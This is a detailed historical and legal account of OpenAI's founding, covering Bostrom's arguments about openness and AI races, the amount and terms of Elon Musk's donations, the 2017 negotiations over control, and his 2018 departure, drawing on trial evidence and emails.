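Bostrom agreed that a project might start open, collect the benefits and close later, but he saw another drawback. If a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, nobody else can rely on its promise to share advanced AI, and rivals who don't trust the promise have more reason to race. Sutskever's plan therefore reduced the risk from careless imitators, but it also made OpenAI less convincing as a protection against monopoly, which was its founding purpose.

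### What did Musk agree to?

The one-word email mattered later because Musk and OpenAI disagreed about what the name meant. In February 2023 Musk tweeted that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was open source (Fortune, 2023). He also testified at the trial that the "open" stood for open source (Robertson, 2026, *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own*). In a March 2024 statement, OpenAI (2024) cited the "Yup" to argue that he had known the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI.

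OpenAI has the better evidence on that narrow point. Musk's hurried "Yup" on January 2 would be weak evidence by itself, but he had also agreed in June 2015 to a plan that left some work unpublished. He also replied "Sounds good" in March 2016 when Brockman sent him draft answers for Wired's fact-checker, which included the statement that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

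In public, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In the emails, Musk agreed only that OpenAI could keep its science secret. Sutskever and Brockman both told him that OpenAI would still share the benefits with everyone, so the emails don't show that he accepted a company that kept its research secret and also sold the results for private profit.

### Would another laboratory speed up the race?

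Bostrom explains why a close race is dangerous even if every competitor would prefer to be careful. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six more months to build after the rest of the AI works. A laboratory two years ahead can finish it and still be first, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. Publishing makes the race closer because everyone then has the same algorithms, and competitors differ only in computing power and data.

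More competitors can also raise the risk that one of them builds AGI without proper safeguards. Suppose each laboratory able to build AGI has an independent one in ten chance of doing so without them. The risk that at least one does is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

Bostrom accepted Musk's main point that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the future. He was much less persuaded that many AI systems would keep each other under control. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw. Rivalry among the systems would not necessarily help people either, just as competition between modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. Still, he called his conclusions tentative and favoured openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals.

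Brockman's answers for Wired are the closest thing to a reply from the founders, although he wrote them before the paper appeared. He repeated that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one, and added, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He said OpenAI would look for the answers and act on what it found. That is a promise to use good judgement, but Bostrom was concerned that a close race leaves little room for it.

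A laboratory could worsen a race by joining it, even if it published nothing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. DeepMind had put some resources into safety research, and a laboratory under competitive pressure has less time for such work.

The founders argued, as Altman had in his first email, that if AGI was coming whatever anyone did, refusing to take part would only leave the field to Google. Musk said Google then had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) report from the trial. Brockman also hoped at first to avoid a contest. In November 2015 he told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter as a neutral group, collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

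But Altman's premise that AGI can't be stopped doesn't answer the objection that OpenAI could make it arrive sooner. If OpenAI did, researchers of the kind Musk had just funded would have less time to work on the control problem, which would make his gift less useful.

Musk now concedes much of this. In July 2026 he told The Economist's editor-in-chief that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total hold on AI. He said that OpenAI's founding and the later departure of the people who started Anthropic had sped up the race, which he hadn't intended, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk competes with both companies, but his admission is more believable because he was criticising his own decision. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come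 so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. We can't test what would have happened without OpenAI. The founders did achieve one of their aims, since Google no longer has the field to itself.

### How fear of DeepMind shaped hiring and pay

Brockman's neutral group was competing for staff before it was publicly announced. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering and called this his "absolute top priority 24/7". Drafts of the announcement from three days earlier had warned recruits that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but the published version replaced that line with "the work is difficult".

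The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised them to $275,000 and asked each researcher to promise to ignore all counter-offers. A researcher's annual salary was now larger than the average FLI grant, which had to support a project for up to three years. Musk testified that recruiting Sutskever from Google ended his friendship with Page, who never spoke to him again.

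In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. The only basis he gave for these numbers was DeepMind's resources, and he said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He told the others to hire the best people in the world and to produce something significant within six to nine months, so that key talent would take notice. Sutskever replied that a conventionally significant result was feasible in that time, but that a result that changed the field would take longer and carry more risk.

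Two days later Brockman asked how far to go on pay. OpenAI was offering new hires $175,000 plus a bonus of around $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares. Musk told him to go higher. Unless OpenAI hired the very best people, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind." He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

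Musk offered no evidence of that philosophy. DeepMind's founders had signed the FLI letter that Musk gave as his reason for the 2015 gift, and Hassabis had written to him about safety only seven weeks earlier. Musk also distrusted Hassabis personally. According to AI Directory, Brockman recalled a dinner at which Musk asked, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" AI Directory also attributes to Musk a 2016 email comparing DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with toys.

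The fear pushed up salaries and set a deadline for results, and Musk didn't mention safety research in the unredacted parts of his February emails. He could reasonably have argued that a laboratory nobody wanted to join would have no influence on safety. In April, he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI as a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

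By December 2016, comparing OpenAI with DeepMind had made Musk doubt OpenAI's legal form again. He told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because the "sense of urgency is not as high". He raised that point again in the 2017 talks about a for-profit company.

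## How much did Musk give OpenAI, and on what terms?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total, including $5 million a quarter in late 2016, when he was complaining that a nonprofit lacked urgency. Published figures range from $15 million to $1 billion, mostly because people counted different things, but also because Musk overstated the amount.

### Why the published figures differ

The $1 billion was a promise by a group of donors. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to an email OpenAI released in 2024. The launch announcement credited the $1 billion to Musk, Altman, Brockman and several others, including Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon. At the trial, Musk agreed he had said he would commit up to $1 billion himself, as The Verge reported in *I did say that I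 would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later he told CNBC it was "some number on the order of $50 million". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) showed that he could not have given $100 million. OpenAI's nonprofit had received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, and TechCrunch could attribute $75.8 million of that to other donors, which left at most $57.4 million for Musk. The real figure was probably lower, because the $75.8 million included nothing from Thiel, two other founding donors, six later ones and several companies. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to Musk.

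Estimates of Musk's gifts narrowed during his lawsuit against OpenAI. In his first complaint, in February 2024, Musk said he had given more than $44 million, and OpenAI answered days later that he had given less than $45 million. Journalists often used $45 million after that, as in Eslinger's *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (2026). But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk gave the same number in April 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on the witness stand, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

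| Date | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch announcement | $1 billion | Promises by all the founding donors together |
| March 2023 | Musk on Twitter | About $100 million | His own gifts, overstated |
| May 2023 | Musk on CNBC | "On the order of $50 million" | His own gifts, by his estimate |
| May 2023 | TechCrunch | About $15 million | Gifts that public filings link to Musk |
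| May 2023 | TechCrunch | At most $57.4 million | All donations minus those from other known donors |
| February 2024 | Musk's first complaint | More than $44 million | His gifts from 2016 to September 2020 |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Less than $45 million | All his gifts to the nonprofit |
| January 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers | About $38 million | Quarterly gifts and office rent, 2016 to 2020 |
| April 2026 | Musk's testimony | $38 million | His gifts "in strict monetary terms" |

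The best figure is $38 million. Gonzalez Rogers treated it as undisputed, and Musk accepted it under oath, although a higher one would have helped him. It also fits OpenAI's 2024 statement that other donors had given more than $90 million, which leaves less than $43.2 million for Musk if the nonprofit received $133.2 million in all. It isn't clear why the figure in his first complaint was about $6 million higher.

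### How the money reached OpenAI

Musk sent the cash through YC.org, a nonprofit associated with Altman. OpenAI told him to do this in 2016 because it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to recognise it as a charity. YC.org acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes tax-deductible gifts for a project that doesn't yet have its own tax exemption. The Musk Foundation, Musk's private charity, gave YC.org $10 million that year, and YC.org gave $10 million to OpenAI.

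TechCrunch found the next $5 million in YC.org's audited accounts. A single unnamed contributor, very likely Musk, had supplied $15 million of YC.org's $16.6 million in revenue for 2016. TechCrunch described $15 million as definitely traceable, but this $5 million of it was an inference, although a sound one.

Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. The funds could legally have refused his advice to make grants to OpenAI, but according to Gonzalez Rogers, neither side in the lawsuit identified a time when a fund or YC.org failed to pass the money on as he directed.

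This route also hid the donor. TechCrunch found that the Musk Foundation put $18.7 million into Fidelity's charitable fund in 2017 and 2018, and that the fund gave OpenAI $7.8 million between 2018 and 2020. But the fund has many donors, so TechCrunch couldn't tell whose money OpenAI received.

Musk's gifts were mainly rent and quarterly payments. He paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020, or about $3.2 million a year. Subtracting the rent from $38 million leaves $25.3 million, which is close to five quarterly payments of $5 million. If the $15 million in YC.org's accounts came from three of those payments, he made the other two in 2017. That fits Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, which reports that the quarterly payments lasted about a year.

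Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, testified after Musk. The lawyers showed him a summary of about 60 donations to OpenAI, and he said that Musk had directed them and that he himself had helped carry out all of them, Adi Robertson reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. Most of the 60 were probably rent payments, since four years of monthly rent would account for nearly 50.

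Musk also gave four Teslas, which went to OpenAI employees as bonuses. TechCrunch found that OpenAI had valued the cars at $248,295 and later upgrades at $14,105. Musk testified that he had bought them at full price and given them to the employees personally, which would mean they were not a charitable donation. But both sides had already agreed in writing that he gave them to OpenAI, and Birchall was questioned about a confirmation sent to Musk that listed their value as a donation.

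### When the payments stopped

The quarterly gifts stopped in 2017. In an email shown at the trial, Birchall wrote that a payment had been "ready to go out" when he learned that Musk had paused the funding during the talks about OpenAI's future structure.

Musk kept paying the rent for three more years. He paid just under $10 million of it after leaving the board in February 2018, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. Accounts in which his giving ends in 2018, such as Fortune's (2025), omit these later payments.

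Musk testified that he stopped paying the rent because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced that licence on 22 September 2020, according to Piedmont Exedra, eight days after his last payment. The dates are compatible with his explanation, because he paid monthly and the announcement came before his next payment would have been due.

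Musk also said that he gave more than $10 million after Altman and Brockman assured him in September 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, as The Verge reported in *After I received these reassurances that OpenAI would continue* (2026). The court's figures support his claim, and they also show that he had given more than two-thirds of his $38 million before the assurances and that almost all of what he gave afterwards was rent.

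### How much of OpenAI's funding was his?

Musk's $38 million was 28.5% of the $133.2 million that the nonprofit received through 2021. His share would be 33% if he had given the $44 million stated in his first complaint, and 75% if he had given the $100 million he claimed on Twitter. Donations in 2021 were only $3,066, so ending the count in 2020 would barely change these percentages.

Musk was OpenAI's largest donor whose name is known. Open Philanthropy, which had added money to FLI's 2015 grant round, gave OpenAI $30 million between 2017 and 2019, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Another $30 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, so the original donor is unknown.

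Musk's money mattered more at the start than the share suggests. OpenAI spent $2.3 million on cloud computing in 2016, so one of his $5 million quarterly payments would have covered that year's bill twice. In 2018, after those payments had stopped, the bill was $30.6 million, and the same amount would have covered about two months.

Musk's donations to OpenAI were also large compared with his support for safety research. Every quarter, he gave OpenAI an amount equal to half his entire FLI pledge. The roughly $15 million he gave in 2016 was more than twice the AI Impacts guest post's estimate of spending across the whole AI safety field that year.

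### Did the gifts carry conditions?

Savitt asked Musk whether he had used a lawyer to set terms for his donations. "No, but it was obviously started as a nonprofit," Musk answered, pointing to the founding charter's ban on private gain. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers had already questioned why he put in so much money without a written contract (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on Musk's donations, and none could, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The witnesses included Birchall, Musk's former chief of staff Sam Teller and his adviser Shivon Zilis. Birchall's answer is stronger evidence than the others' because he handled the payments and would probably have seen any written restriction. He also works for Musk, so he had a strong reason to mention one. Still, his answer doesn't rule out an understanding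 between Musk and the other founders.

This mattered because a donor who gives money to a charity usually can't control how the charity uses it later. An exception is a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use property only for the purpose for which it was given. To create one, a donor must show an intention to do so, hand over property and have a charitable purpose. Under the legal guide that Gonzalez Rogers applied, an outright gift to a university for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to support medical research does.

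She cited a California case involving a gift with much clearer terms. A foundation paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on the condition that the money would move to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the requirements. UCLA took the money but failed to hire a qualified surgeon, and the court let the foundation sue. Musk had no comparable document. He said he gave on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

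OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion to end the case before trial that these were just its own public commitments, which apply to every donation it receives. If those commitments created a trust, it said, every donor to a charity could claim one. It had also stated in its tax filings and audited accounts that it had received no restricted gifts, and it said that Musk had access to those documents and never objected. The only gift with specific instructions was the Teslas. Musk named the four employees who should get them, and those employees received them.

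Gonzalez Rogers wasn't persuaded that a condition must go beyond the charity's mission. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though such research is already part of the hospital's work. She found enough evidence on both sides for a jury to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

The condition about open source looks weaker. In its founding certificate, OpenAI promised only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and Musk had agreed by email in January 2016 that OpenAI could become less open. OpenAI dropped the reference to open source from its certificate in April 2020, and Musk kept paying the rent for five more months.

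Musk has a better case that his funding was conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. On 20 September 2017 he told the other founders to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. That is close to a written condition, and Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But Musk had already made the quarterly gifts, so by itself his message could set terms for little except the rent he paid later. For the earlier money, he had to rely on the founding documents and what the founders had told one another. His complaint, as reproduced in *OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*, also cites a draft charter from April 2018 and a statement from March 2019, but both came after the quarterly gifts.

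Giving through intermediaries created another difficulty for Musk. His agreements with the funds and YC.org described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". OpenAI argued that he therefore couldn't attach conditions to the grants these organisations later made, and that there was no sign that they had attached any themselves. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could still sue, because the intermediaries had made the grants on his advice. He then had to prove that the grants came with conditions.

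Musk also told the court that he had contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI wouldn't exist without him. OpenAI argued that even if this were true, it couldn't support his trust claim, because a trust requires property, and time, advice and reputation don't count as property.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury in closing arguments that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and didn't rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict left open whether his donations had come with conditions.

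## Why did Musk leave OpenAI?

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, five months after the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit company. He then tried to attach OpenAI to Tesla before leaving, and they refused that too. OpenAI says he left because he couldn't control the laboratory, while Musk says he was losing confidence in the people who ran it. Most of the correspondence is now public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it in chronological order.

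### Why the founders thought they needed billions

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of his fortnightly updates. He explained that a laboratory could use compute, the computing power for training and running AI systems, either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. A large cluster of machines used to help only with running many experiments, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. But researchers had learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, to run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in a similar time. Sutskever thought big, fast experiments produced 95% of progress. The smallest cluster that could compete was therefore 10 to 100 times bigger than before, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

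Sutskever estimated the cost of this a month later, in an email that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. The new chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected the spending to grow exponentially, but thought that "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware."

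A nonprofit could have paid the first bill with the $5 million Musk was giving each quarter. But $10 billion is about 75 times all the donations OpenAI's nonprofit received through 2021, so the case for taking investors depended on Sutskever's forecast. Parts of that forecast were far too optimistic, such as his expectation that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, but he was right that costs would soar. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier.

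Musk was already open to changing OpenAI's legal form. On 13 July he discussed a merger with Cerebras, an AI chip start-up, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman reported afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and added that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at a later date, which he marked "??".

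On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top players at a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game that people normally play in teams of five. The software improved as OpenAI gave it more computing power, so the win supported Sutskever's argument for bigger clusters. It also gave the founders a public success to show investors. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" and told his co-founders it was time for OpenAI's next step.

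### The terms Musk wanted

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and carried messages between Musk and the others, sent him a list of Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns on 28 August. She thought they would accept near-full control by Musk at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They insisted only that nobody have absolute control of AGI, so power had to spread out after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go and start a company.

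Musk kept negotiating anyway. Text messages between Zilis and Brockman on 4 September describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September he proposed appointing four directors himself and giving the other founders three seats. He said he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or 16 if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With four of 16 seats, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

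OpenAI's summary of this email in its 2024 timeline quoted the words about initial control and left out "but this will change quickly", though OpenAI printed the full email underneath. In April 2026, Musk likewise told the jury that his majority stake and his share of the board, four of seven seats, would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, just as his stake in Tesla had fallen to around 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

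The email supports Musk's account of his stated intentions, but it also contains a rule that would have let him change his mind. The rule required all but one of the existing directors to consent to any new director. Once Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, he could have blocked every new director and kept his majority indefinitely. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control. This is Altman's account, but it is consistent with the email, in which Musk set no date for giving up control.

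Some of the more striking claims about the talks come from the recollections of people Musk was suing. Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity himself, DW reported. Altman also recalled that when the founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI says Musk told the others on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

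There is better evidence that Musk asked to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him in an email that he had said he hated being a chief executive but needed the post so that everyone would know he was in charge. His replies that day didn't dispute this.

Musk also took a practical step towards a for-profit company when Birchall, acting for him, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September. According to Brockman's notes of a call that month, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". By "B-corp" the founders meant a public benefit corporation. Musk said the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

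Musk's lawyers later quoted his words about a philanthropic endeavour as evidence that he had insisted OpenAI stay one. But in the longer passage, he was describing the company that would come after the nonprofit. The registration, an official record from the time, shows that in September 2017 Musk was willing to move OpenAI's work into a for-profit company that he would control. It doesn't prove he would have accepted one run by somebody else.

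### "Honest Thoughts" and the reply

Sutskever and Brockman had second thoughts on 19 September, just before making a final commitment. The next day they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk enough to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. But his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they expected him to keep that control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended now. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

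In the same email they questioned Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive. They didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him and noted that his reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. OpenAI's summary of the email covers only the criticism of Musk, but Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* gave the doubts about Altman equal weight. The senders also blamed themselves, admitting that they had kept quiet about control partly because they were thinking of a financial return in two or three years. The email is unusually good evidence because it is embarrassing for everyone involved, including the people who sent it.

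Musk answered nine minutes later with his ultimatum that they either leave or commit to the nonprofit before he would fund it again. Within the hour he added that he wasn't pressing them to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table." After losing the argument over control, then, he demanded that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and he stayed on its board for five more months. OpenAI's short version, in which Musk didn't get control and walked away, leaves out this demand. The demand also suited him, since he co-chaired the nonprofit and was its largest donor.

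Brockman told the jury about a confrontation with Musk in 2017. He and Sutskever had offered Musk shared control, and Musk thought in silence for several minutes before saying "I decline", according to AIChief. Then he stormed around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me, physically attack me," Brockman testified. Musk grabbed a painting, said he would cut off his funding until the two men quit, and left. Zilis called that night to tell them it wasn't over, according to *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*. These details come from Brockman's testimony, but Musk's written ultimatum confirms that he threatened to cut off funding. After Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations, according to OpenAI.

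### Brockman's journal

On 22 September Zilis wrote to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else. She also wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the two men and wanted ten days away to think.

By OpenAI's account, Zilis returned in early October with Musk's terms for that guarantee. He wanted two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never agreed. At the trial, Zilis conceded under questioning by Eddy that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Her concession is significant because she worked for Musk and has four children with him.

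Brockman was still weighing Musk's terms when he wrote the private notes on 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit and quoted parts as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI then published longer passages.

| Words that Musk's lawyers quoted | What Brockman wrote around them |
|---|---|
| The "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | It wasn't clear how to get there. Earlier in the notes, Sutskever says he could also be happy with a nonprofit. |
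| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | They should say instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | This follows a meeting with Musk that Brockman thought had gone as well as it could. Musk had supported their plan to seek donations. |

The longer passages weaken the charge that Brockman was planning to lie. He was working out what he could honestly tell Musk, and he concluded that he couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit. He wrote that if they made that claim and started a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie."

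But the notes also damage OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected that if they started a for-profit company without Musk, Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting one. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred. Musk certainly knew in July, but in September Zilis told him in writing that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. OpenAI says the two later asked Zilis whether a for-profit company with Musk was still possible, and she answered that it might be in six to nine months. If that is right, Musk's go-between knew they hadn't dropped the idea, but the evidence for that conversation is OpenAI's account.

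Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted Brockman with another journal entry from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion when Molo questioned him. The entry is unflattering, but Brockman and Sutskever had already told Musk in "Honest Thoughts" that money was influencing them.

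### The Tesla proposal

OpenAI says that a few weeks after the talks collapsed, Musk called the failure a happy accident because the new company could never have raised enough money. He now wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars and much more later. The Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* describes trial evidence that he considered making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary, or hiring Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to lead a new AI laboratory there. Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026).

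By OpenAI's account, Musk asked early in 2017 for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues spent significant time on it. One of the colleagues was Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher and one of OpenAI's best people. Musk then recruited him to work at Tesla full-time, which was a clear conflict of interest because Musk was co-chair of OpenAI's board.

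In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. OpenAI says Musk at first agreed that this could raise $10 billion. On 31 January he rejected it in writing because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Karpathy had just sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

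OpenAI's timeline describes this email as a warning that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. Musk didn't go that far until the next day, after Karpathy sent him a longer analysis. Karpathy thought OpenAI was "burning cash" and could never match Google's scale. He thought publishing its research might even be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computing power. The most promising option, he wrote, was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow." OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car in two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the analysis and commented that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance was small.

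Karpathy was right about the cost of competing, but he was recommending his own employer, Tesla. In September, when the question was whether Tesla should buy Cerebras, Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' return didn't match OpenAI's mission. The Tesla proposal makes it hard to believe that Musk objected to profit as such, since Tesla is a for-profit company with no charity in charge of it. He may still have objected to a for-profit company run by people he didn't trust.

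Brockman answered Musk's warning late on 31 January, before Musk resigned. He wanted to expand OpenAI instead, and he wrote that it should try its best to "remain a non-profit" because its duty was to humanity. He also told Musk that OpenAI was looking at investors, that rich people were much keener to invest than to donate, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

### The resignation

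Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says he encouraged them to raise billions of dollars a year, and told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because no other organization could get that much money. In its motion to end the case, OpenAI (2025) dated his resignation to 21 February. But on 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was technically still a director and suggested a one-line resignation to send to Altman.

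OpenAI publicly attributed Musk's departure to a possible future conflict with Tesla's AI work. That explanation had some basis. In the same message, Zilis told Musk that Karpathy was drafting a possible announcement of a "full-stack AI lab" at Tesla. But the conflict had already begun when Musk hired Karpathy, and OpenAI didn't mention Musk's two failed attempts to take control of the organization.

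Musk's warning of 31 January is the best evidence of his reasons, because he wrote it three weeks before he left, when no lawsuit was in prospect. He said he was "not happy with how things have been managed" and so had had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months. Either they would fix things and he would become much more involved, or he would "drop to near zero" and publicly reduce his association. He would not accept a mismatch between his perceived and actual influence. In that email he complained about Google's lead, the weak board and the management, but didn't mention safety or a broken promise to stay a nonprofit.

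At the trial, Musk said that he was excited about the other founders at first, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 decided that they were betraying their promise. By then he had been gone for more than four years, so the betrayal can't be why he left. He said he began to lose confidence during the 2017 negotiations, and his emails from that winter support this. Brockman testified that Musk "gave up" on OpenAI (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The emails support a combination of the two accounts. Musk no longer trusted the management, he expected Google to win, and he couldn't get enough control to change either.

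### Shivon Zilis after the split

Zilis invested in AI companies as a venture capitalist before she became involved with OpenAI. Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer in OpenAI's early days, but she chose to advise it unpaid for ten hours a week. She met Musk there and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink.

After Musk left the board, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or start distancing herself. He chose the first. In March 2018 she told him that Altman wanted four or five large companies to invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. In April she added that the money would go into an unusual subsidiary, and that much of the first round would probably come from Hoffman. Musk therefore knew the outline of OpenAI's capped-profit company almost a year before the public did.

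Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020 and had twins with Musk through IVF in 2021. She kept his paternity from Altman and Brockman until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay until 2023. That year, she voted for the $10 billion Microsoft investment that Musk later called the theft of the charity.

OpenAI's lawyers used private messages to argue that she had kept Musk informed of the company's decisions, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Her emails show that she did so in 2018, before she was a director. She testified that she didn't discuss her board work with him after she joined the board. OpenAI says she also helped it deal with Musk when he lashed out.

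### "Billions per year"

Altman kept Musk informed too. On 17 December 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

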